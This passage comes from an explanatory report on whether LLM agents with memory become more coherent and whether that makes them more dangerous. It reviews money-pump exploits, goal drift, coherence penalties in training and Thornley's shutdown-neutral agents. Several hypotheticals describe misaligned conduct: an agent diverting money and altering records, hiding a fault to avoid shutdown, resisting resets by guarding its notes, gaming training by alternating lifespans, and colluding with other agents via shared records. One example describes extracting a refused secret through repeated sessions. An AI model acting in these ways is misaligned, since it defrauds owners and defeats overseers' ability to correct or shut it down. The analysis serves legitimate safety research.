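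P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

μ and σ² are the average and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. When one set of averages and variances predicts most of the choices, a single ranking with some noise explains the model's preferences.

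The fit improved with model size. Larger models also chose more decisively, and fewer of their preferences formed cycles. If coin tosses decided the pairwise choices among three options, those choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

That is a big improvement, but a trader needs only one circle to exploit a model. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so a rate of 1% would leave roughly 207,000 circles. The results also hide a weakness that a trader could use, because Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the combined result is an even split, which looks like indifference. A trader could put his own option first every time and collect a small fee for each swap.

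Later studies have found less order. Andrews cites stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) that found substantial remaining incoherence, and considers the strength of the original finding contested. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on moral dilemmas at six levels of severity, each presented in two orders. Of the 60 resulting sets of choices, 36 each fitted a single ranking of moral principles. In only eight of those did the model also make each choice at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

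These results suggest that the ranking depends on how serious the case is and on the order in which the model reads about it. They don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, who were looking for an overall trend rather than perfect consistency. But larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training data and later training, so the trend can't show that long tasks made the models more coherent.

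### Longer runs

By contrast, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer models spend reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their mistakes become. In several of the paper's experiments, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. But the paper uses "incoherence" in a different sense from this report, to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which differs between runs, rather than from bias, which is the same in every run.

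Suppose the shop will sell 100 cans next week. An agent that forecasts 80 in every run has no incoherence by this measure, because all of its error is bias. An agent that forecasts 80, 100 and 120 in three runs is right on average, so all of its error is variance and it has the maximum incoherence. The cola agent that goes round the circle every week would count as perfectly coherent, although a broker can take $3 from it each time.

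The finding still matters for exploitation because, as Goldstein pointed out, a trader can repeat an offer until a variable agent accepts it. If agents become more variable over long tasks, a patient trader has more chances to exploit them. But harder tasks also tend to take longer, so some of the added variability may come from difficulty rather than length.

Goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions, is closer to the kind of incoherence a broker could exploit. An agent that values profit in the morning and staff requests by the evening might swap the crisps for the fruit and later pay to swap back. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with scaffolding, kept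 to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which mostly held to their goals. But many of them drifted when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had drifted. Persistent memory could cause the same problem by carrying a lapse from one session into the next. Better training may explain why newer models resist the pressure in a single run, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training on long tasks from other changes between model generations.

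### Penalties for incoherence

Developers can train for coherence directly instead of waiting for it to appear as a side effect. Andrews proposes measuring incoherence and penalising it during training, using representation theorems, which show that behaviour meets certain conditions if and only if some probability distribution, utility function or both could explain it. De Finetti's theorem on Dutch books is one example. The conditions in these theorems can be checked without knowing which answers are right.

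The penalty for beliefs is the guaranteed profit per dollar staked from the earlier sections. For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about purchases at different prices. Suppose the shop agent has $20 each week for cola and fruit:

| Week | Cola | Fruit | What the agent buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $4 | 2 cola, 4 fruit | $16 |
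| 2 | $4 | $2 | 4 cola, 2 fruit | $16 |

In each week, the agent could have bought the other week's basket for $4 less than it spent. It therefore ranked each basket above the other, which no utility function that values more of both goods can explain. The contradiction disappears if the comparison uses a budget of 80% of what the agent spent, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

A third penalty covers beliefs and preferences together. The model buys tickets that each pay out in one possible state of the world, and the penalty is zero if a single probability distribution and a single utility function for money explain all its purchases. This could detect a model that gives coherent probabilities but doesn't act on them, like some that Yamin and colleagues tested.

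Andrews would put each problem in several wordings and count any mismatch between the answers as a violation. The tests apply within one role at a time, so a model could pass all of them as a forecaster and again as a shopkeeper, and a trader could still profit from differences between its answers in the two roles. Andrews also does not report training a model this way. The proposal fits a wider programme that Pres, Li and colleagues set out in a 2026 position paper, *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*. According to Andrews, they argue that many of the things developers want from a model are requirements on how its answers to related questions fit together, so developers should train for that fit directly.

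### A bettor inside the training

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, has tried something like this on small models. He starts from a proof about ordinary next-word training. Suppose two authors with different styles each wrote half of the training text, and the first asserts a claim that the second denies. The model predicts the text best by answering "yes" with probability 0.7 when a question's style is 70% likely to be the first author's, and with probability 0.3 when it is 30% likely. But consider a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. A bettor can buy it from the model for 30 cents in one style and sell it back for 70 in the other. More text won't remove the mismatch, because the training never compares the two answers.

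One could object that the model has done nothing wrong, since style is evidence about who wrote the text. Dragonevskiy replies that a customer's wording is no evidence about whether their claim is true. The model's prediction is correct, but making such predictions is the wrong skill for an assistant.

He therefore added a simulated bettor to the training and penalised the model by the profit the bettor could guarantee. The bettor could combine at most two prices, either for a claim and its negation or for one claim in two formats, such as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. In two of the first experiment's four runs, which used a model with 1.5 billion weights, the model became more consistent but less accurate. It either put everything near 50% or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

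A second experiment also scored the model's probabilities against known facts. The table shows the guaranteed profit in cents per dollar staked and includes a later test without the bettor.

| Training | A claim and its negation (median) | One claim in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Right answers only | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Right answers and accurate probabilities | 11.8 | 13.7 |
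| The same, with the bettor | 0.15 | 4.1 |

Scoring each answer against the facts helped with negation, but only comparing answers with each other reduced inconsistency across formats, as expected from the two-task example. Chandak and colleagues did find that answers to different wordings became more consistent after training on accuracy alone. But their model was larger, their training was much longer, and their questions didn't switch languages, so both results can be right. The bettor's penalty didn't lower accuracy. The model trained with it got 84.8% of new facts right, compared with 83.2% for training on right answers only.

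Dragonevskiy also predicted that training against bettors who combine two claims would help with new pairs but not with sets of three. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Ana is older than Ben", 0.9 to "Ben is older than Carl" and 0.5 to "Ana is older than Carl". Any two of these are consistent, but the first two together require at least 0.8 for the third. A bettor who can combine all three can sell the model tickets on the first two for $1.80 and buy one on the third for 50 cents, which guarantees a profit of at least 30 cents. Training has to stop at some set size, because checking larger sets of claims quickly becomes impractical.

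In the first experiment, sets that joined two claims with "and" showed no change beyond noise. In the second, sets like the one about Ana, Ben and Carl became more consistent in all ten runs, even though the bettor never used them. The profit a bettor could guarantee from these sets averaged 0.15 cents per dollar, compared with 0.36 before training and 2 after training on right answers only. Dragonevskiy suggests that coherence spreads to other sets that use the same words, so a model trained on pairs containing "older than" also handles those words better in longer chains. Because the model's answers to these sets had so little incoherence before training, this is a weak test of whether coherence would spread to a whole business.

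The paper has one author and has had no outside peer review. The method was less stable on a model with 7 billion weights, where one of four runs collapsed, although four more runs with adjusted settings did not. Before this training, that model already looked almost perfectly coherent on many questions, but it gave nearly certain answers to almost everything, including questions about fictional people. A model that assigns 100% probability to a claim and 0% to its negation is consistent even if it is guessing. The same doubt applies to the decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models, which they say could be random.

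### Memory or the developer's choice

The bettor's penalty is a clear case of coherence pressure, since the model changes in response to a penalty for incoherence. But memory plays no part, because the model answers in separate sessions and the software compares the answers only during training. A developer chose to impose the penalty, much as Buchanan and Foster chose how cautious their fine-tuned model should be about risk, and a developer who doesn't care about coherence can leave it out.

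Joint rewards over long tasks make memory matter, because notes and stock records let choices in one session affect results in another. In the fruit example, a developer who simply rewards the agent for having more money in the till on Tuesday night also penalises the self-defeating trade. This is the most plausible way for steps 3 and 4 to hold without anyone aiming at coherence, and the pressure toward coherence should grow as developers train on longer jobs.

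Training would still push toward coherence only over the period that each reward covers. A simulated year gives one score for thousands of decisions, so a developer short of computing power might divide it into 52 weeks and score each separately. Any loss that takes more than a week to appear would then go unpenalized, like the fruit contract in the separate tasks. None of the experiments above trained a model with persistent memory on long tasks and then measured its coherence across sessions, so the strength of this pressure in practice is unknown.

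While an agent is at work, its notes change every day, but its weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. The next version can learn from a year of broker's fees in the shop's records only if the developer trains it on those records and counts the fees in the reward. If the reward is total sales, the next version will learn to sell more but will keep paying the broker.

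## Whether more coherent agents would be more dangerous

Step 5 of the argument is that an agent with unified preferences and beliefs is more dangerous than one without them. Goldstein has some sympathy with this, because he thinks the exploitability of language models might help people control them. But most of the conclusions about safety that he draws from his proof look weaker once a model has persistent memory.

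### Draining a rogue system's resources

Goldstein imagines that by 2040 language models outperform people at every task, control large resources throughout the economy, and begin to have goals that conflict with humanity's. People could then shrink those resources by repeatedly offering the models losing trades. He thinks this would work at first even if the models knew they were exploitable, because they would still pick their words by probability and so accept the trades.

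But the text in a model's context affects its word probabilities. Suppose a rogue shop agent has gone round the circle of cola suppliers once, and its notes list the three $1 payments. When the broker comes back, the notes are in the context beside the new offer, and the most likely answer may well be no. In Goldstein's example, the model can only choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A. An agent in a market can also decline to trade, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that gives that answer the highest probability every time, so the agent could keep its circular preferences and stop dealing with brokers.

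A capable system might keep trading at a loss for a while if its notes left out the fees, or if the broker used a new name for each offer. But a human accountant could spot the loss by comparing two balances, and so could a system that does every task better than people, so the plan is most likely to work on systems that pose little threat.

Draining a rogue system's money by exploiting its inconsistent bets would be slow. At the rate Andrews and Sarkar measured for GPT-OSS-120B, a bettor would have to place over $480 million in bets to guarantee a profit of $1 million. Against Mistral Small 3.2, about $5 million would be enough. Both figures come from questions asked in separate sessions, and when GPT-OSS-120B saw all the questions together, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. Authorities that can trade with a rogue system can probably also ask its bank to freeze the account, which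 is faster.

Anyone else could use the same weakness, so a thief could drain a well-behaved company agent's funds with the trades that Goldstein would reserve for a rogue one. A developer who left models exploitable as a safeguard would constantly put customers' money at risk in return for some protection in an emergency.

### Shorter conversations

Goldstein suggests that models with smaller context windows may be safer, since a model can avoid exploitation within one context. His example is Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in 2023. As conversations with Sydney got longer, it threatened users and ranted. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and added a broom button that started a new one. Goldstein worries that a model's preferences could become stable over a long conversation, removing the instability that makes money pumps possible.

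Sydney is a poor example of coherence making an agent more dangerous, because it became less stable as conversations went on. Microsoft's limit on conversation length makes sense as protection against drift, which Geng and colleagues later measured in newer models. But nothing in the episode suggests that long conversations made Sydney's preferences more consistent, or that consistency was the problem.

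Limiting context length also does little if the agent keeps notes. An agent may start a new context every hour, but if it begins each one by reading a summary of the last, its aims can survive for as long as the summaries record them. The limit would have to cover the notes too, and then the agent would struggle with ordinary work, as the café agent Mona did when old orders dropped out of its context window. A short memory does restrict an agent's plans, including harmful ones, but that benefit comes from forgetting and would remain even if nobody ever offered the agent a money pump.

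### Resisting a reset

Goldstein also considers whether a model would resist having its conversation restarted. If the real agent is the model, with stable preferences across contexts, it has little reason to object, because the next context will pursue the same goals. An agent of the context, which ends when its context does, could have a successor that wants very different things. Goldstein concludes that such an agent may resist the reset and consider it a form of death.

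To prevent a reset, an agent has to care about something beyond its own context, know that the reset is coming and have some way to stop it. An agent that only wants to place today's order loses nothing if the reset comes afterwards. The risk also depends on where the agent's goals come from. If the owner tells every new session to run the shop at a profit, a session that cares about profit loses little in a reset. The risk is greater with an aim that arose during the conversation, because nobody will give that aim to the next session.

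An agent with persistent memory may try to protect its notes rather than keep its context open, since a note can tell the next session what to pursue. Such an agent might accept every reset and object only when someone tries to delete or edit its notes. A developer can prepare for this by storing the notes where the agent can't lock them and checking what it writes for later sessions.

### Whether next-word prediction sets a limit

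Some people in AI safety expect advanced systems to move toward maximising expected utility, because that would protect them from money pumps. Goldstein replies that the architecture of language models and similar systems prevents them from becoming maximisers, so this barrier may remain for as long as advanced systems rely on next-word prediction.

His own account of contexts weakens this claim. He accepts that a model could one day satisfy probability theory and decision theory within a single context, and for an agent that rereads complete notes, many sessions are much like a single context. The barrier is therefore weakest for agents with long tasks and good records, which are the ones most able to carry out a harmful plan.

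Even a firm barrier would give limited protection, because a system can do great harm without maximising anything exactly. A burglar whose preference between cash and jewels changes from day to day can still empty a house. Bales expects advanced systems to become more coherent in the situations they meet often, and that might be enough to carry out a harmful plan.

### What coherence could add

The case for step 5 is that coherence makes an agent better at pursuing whatever it wants. In the comments on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) distinguishes two ways of having goals. An agent has weak goals if some outcomes attract it at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She thinks anything with weak goals has a reason to become coherent, and so to acquire strong ones. If the agent is also highly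 intelligent and its goals conflict with people's, it will probably get what it wants and leave people worse off.

Suppose a shop agent wants to divert money to an account that only it controls. The plan takes ten sessions, with steps such as opening the account, changing a supplier's payment details and altering the records. It fails if the agent abandons it in any session. If the agent keeps to the plan in each session with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it completes the plan about 35% of the time. At 0.99, it does so about 90% of the time. A small gain in stability therefore makes a large difference over a long plan. The same is true of honest projects, which is why developers want agents to be stable.

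An inconsistent agent may also reveal its own misconduct. It might hide an invoice in one session, then produce it in the next when the owner asks about the accounts. A coherent agent with bad aims would make fewer of these slips. If models' mistakes vary more from run to run as tasks get longer, as *The Hot Mess of AI* found, accidents may be a more common danger than sustained plots.

Shared records can also help several agents do harm together. Suppose a company's helper agents coordinate a break-in to a competitor's computers by leaving each other messages in a shared record. Their success wouldn't show that they had unified preferences, since agents with different preferences can still cooperate on one task.

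### Coherent in pursuit of what

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that coherence does not imply danger. He is responding to an argument he used to hear often, that a superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so we can model it as maximising expected utility, so it will seek power and kill everyone. Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that lies on the ground and twitches has no use for money or power, yet it perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever twitch it makes in each situation and 0 to everything else.

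A less peculiar example is a shop agent that is perfectly coherent and cares only about never running out of cola. Another coherent agent might value weekly profit only up to $500, though it might still build up reserves to be sure of reaching that amount. Coherence is compatible with all of these aims, and most of the danger depends on which one the agent has.

Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace tries to supply that connection. She agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can make some behaviour more likely, and that whether an agent is coherent depends on its internal preferences as well as its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the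 rest and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace expects an agent with conflicting preferences to end up with a less conflicted version of what it already wanted. AI Impacts says AI systems are likely to start out caring about things like money, points and clicks. Such a system is much more likely to end up pursuing money more shrewdly than wanting one exact sequence of twitches.

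In the comments, Shah accepts most of this. He says he was disputing the step from being intelligent to caring about anything at all. He finds it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and doubts that GPT-3 did. He agrees that if an agent already cares about something simple, coherence gives it a reason to pursue that thing more consistently, but neither he nor Grace knows how strong the effect is. The disputed step matters less for a shop agent, because its instructions supply the goal. An ordinary goal like profit can be enough to cause trouble, such as the price-fixing cartels that Claude Fable 5 formed in Andon Labs' simulations.

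In the same discussion, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, raises the more basic objection that nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but that wouldn't explain what health is. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that health points would still be a great advance if doctors could use them to decide which patients to treat first. Ngo grants this, but says that a designer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong.

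A bettor can calculate a guaranteed profit from exploiting a model's answers without knowing how the model works, much as a doctor might rank patients by their scores. Predicting whether training will give a model dangerous goals is closer to designing the liver, because it requires understanding how goals form inside the network, which a coherence score doesn't provide.

### Giving a language model a memory

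Another exchange under Grace's post, between Shah and a reader who has since deleted their account, concerns memory. The reader described an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which uses its computing time to make its picture of the world more consistent. The reader predicted that if someone connected this oracle to a second memory, it would probably start writing to that memory too, to build a larger consistent picture.

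Shah disagreed with the reader. He wrote that developers could already train a language model to reason step by step, and he thought such a model was close to the reader's oracle. He predicted that if they also let it read from and write to an external database, it would not start using the database in any particularly useful way. He saw no reason why greater intelligence had to change this, except that developers would probably train models specifically to use external memory. He allowed that a sufficiently intelligent oracle might do what the reader described, depending on how it worked.

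Shah's exception now describes ordinary practice, at least in that developers build agents to use notes. Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius its note-taking tools along with the job of running a shop. So what developers have a model do with a memory matters more than whether the model would seek one out on its own.

Shah also described the kind of thinking that worries him, in which a system considers many plans, predicts their results, scores those results by a simple measure that doesn't match what people want, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Some plans take power away from people, and these will often score higher because nobody is left to interfere. But a system that predicted the effects of plans and explained them to people would be very useful without working this way. Shah agreed that such systems can be more or less coherent, but he thought their coherence had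 little to do with whether they would take over the world.

This argument is convincing for oracles. A forecasting model that remembers its earlier answers and makes new ones consistent with them makes better forecasts but still has no plan. A shop agent is a harder case, because its job is to compare plans by expected profit and act on the best one. Memory and coherence extend the reach of its plans, which makes it more dangerous if the profit measure leaves out something people care about.

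### Keeping agents willing to shut down

People have a particular reason to keep an agent from forming a preference for staying in operation. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to prevent this by giving agents incomplete preferences. He intends this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent do what people want and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Those two goals are hard to train because they depend on complicated human judgements, such as that an agent is resisting shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating its user but not if it avoids it by satisfying its user. Incomplete preferences are a simpler condition, so they should be easier to train.

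Complete preferences make it hard to keep an agent neutral about when it is shut down. Suppose an agent running a shop is exactly indifferent between shutting down this Friday with $100 in the till and shutting down next Friday with $150. If the later amount rises by a dollar, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown this Friday. If the earlier amount rises instead, it has a reason to seek shutdown this Friday, which would make it bad at running the shop. It is neutral only when the two outcomes balance exactly, which will rarely happen.

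Thornley would therefore train agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, a condition he calls POST. If the agent will shut down this Friday in any case, it prefers $101 to $100. But it has no preference between any outcome that ends this Friday and any that ends next Friday, whatever the sums, unlike in the choice between the crisps and the fruit, where a $100 discount was enough to create a preference. Thornley counts an agent as having no preference if it chooses at random.

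With some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality+, which means roughly that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores any effect its actions have on how long it will run. Suppose the shop agent has a fault that would lead its owner to switch it off, and it can hide the fault for $10.

| | Shutdown after one week | Shutdown after two weeks | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
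| Work normally | 90% chance, $100 | 10% chance, $200 | $110 |
| Hide the fault | 10% chance, $90 | 90% chance, $190 | $180 |

An agent that maximises expected profit hides the fault. An agent with Neutrality+ uses the same probability of each lifespan for both rows. Working normally earns $10 more in each column, so this agent leaves the fault visible. Thornley applies the same reasoning to an agent with a bad goal, one that wants only to make paperclips, which is the standard example of an AI with the wrong aim.

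The table suggests that the protection depends on resistance making the agent worse off within each lifespan. An agent that lost nothing by hiding the fault would have no reason to leave it visible, and it would have a reason to hide it if doing so also attracted customers.

Pressure toward completeness would undo the scheme. A developer who wanted to protect the agent from every money pump could assign a value to an extra week of operation, and the obvious choice is the profit from that week. The agent would then become the one that hides the fault. Training on long tasks could do the same by accident, since a reward for total profit teaches an agent to value another week by the profit it brings. This is the clearest case for step 5 because the danger comes directly from filling a gap in the agent's preferences.

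Thornley answers that resolute choice would protect the agent without completing its preferences. An agent that remembers giving up a one-week life with $100 for a two-week life can refuse a later offer of a one-week life with $90 without ranking the two lifespans. Petersen's results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* give this some support, because lifespans can form the separate groups that his stronger guarantee requires. If the agent can compare any two lives of the same length but no two of different lengths, the choice between lifespans stays open no matter how many offers it receives.

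Thornley adds that these agents' preferences are complete in deployment. Real actions nearly always leave some chance of shutdown at every moment, so the agent compares options that cover the same lifespans, as in the table. A broker would then find few gaps in its preferences to exploit, and the agent would have less pressure to fill them than an agent choosing between crisps and fruit.

Memory is a bigger problem during training. An agent that can always tell what situation it is in can earn the highest reward without acting at random, so ordinary training may not produce random choices between lifespans. Thornley's method lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. An agent with a log could defeat this by alternating between short and long lives. It would collect the full reward without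 becoming neutral about how long it lives, and after a short life it might give something up to get a long one.

A developer would therefore have to withhold the log during training and supply it afterwards. Anyone who trained the next version on the shop's records would also have to remove the entries about earlier shutdowns. Thornley and his co-authors found that the method worked well on simple reinforcement-learning agents, but a language model with a month of notes is far more complex.

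### The dangers of incoherence

Thornley's agents have incomplete preferences but otherwise need to be fairly coherent. They have to keep to their plans and weigh outcomes consistently within each lifespan. They also have to be neutral about shutdown in every session, because an agent would be unsafe in any session where it wasn't.

The same problem affects safety testing. When an agent's answers change with the wording of a question or with an irrelevant remark, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Suppose an agent refuses to reveal a customer's address 99 times in 100, and its answers in separate sessions are independent. Someone who asks in 100 sessions has a 63% chance of getting the address at least once. Goldstein's patient trader uses the same strategy to gain a fee rather than a secret. A record of refusals shared across sessions would help, as long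 as outsiders couldn't add a false approval to it.

Malicious outsiders can also steer an agent without taking anything from it. A broker can decide whether the shop ends up with crisps or fruit by choosing the order of his offers, and a malicious outsider could do the same with two security policies that the agent can't rank. He can supply a harmful goal himself if the agent has no settled view on the matter. A coherent agent with decent aims would be harder to use in this way, although a false record or a convincing lie could still mislead it.

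Incoherent agents are also bad at keeping commitments. An agent might promise on Monday to report every fault to its owner, then decide on Thursday that a particular fault isn't worth mentioning, without meaning to deceive anyone on either day. If people ever need to bargain with a powerful AI system, for example by offering it resources in return for accepting inspections, they will need some assurance that later sessions will honour the deal. Notes recording the agent's promise help only if later sessions treat it as binding. The same unreliability would make the agent a poor partner in a conspiracy, since other agents couldn't count on it to keep a secret or carry out its part.
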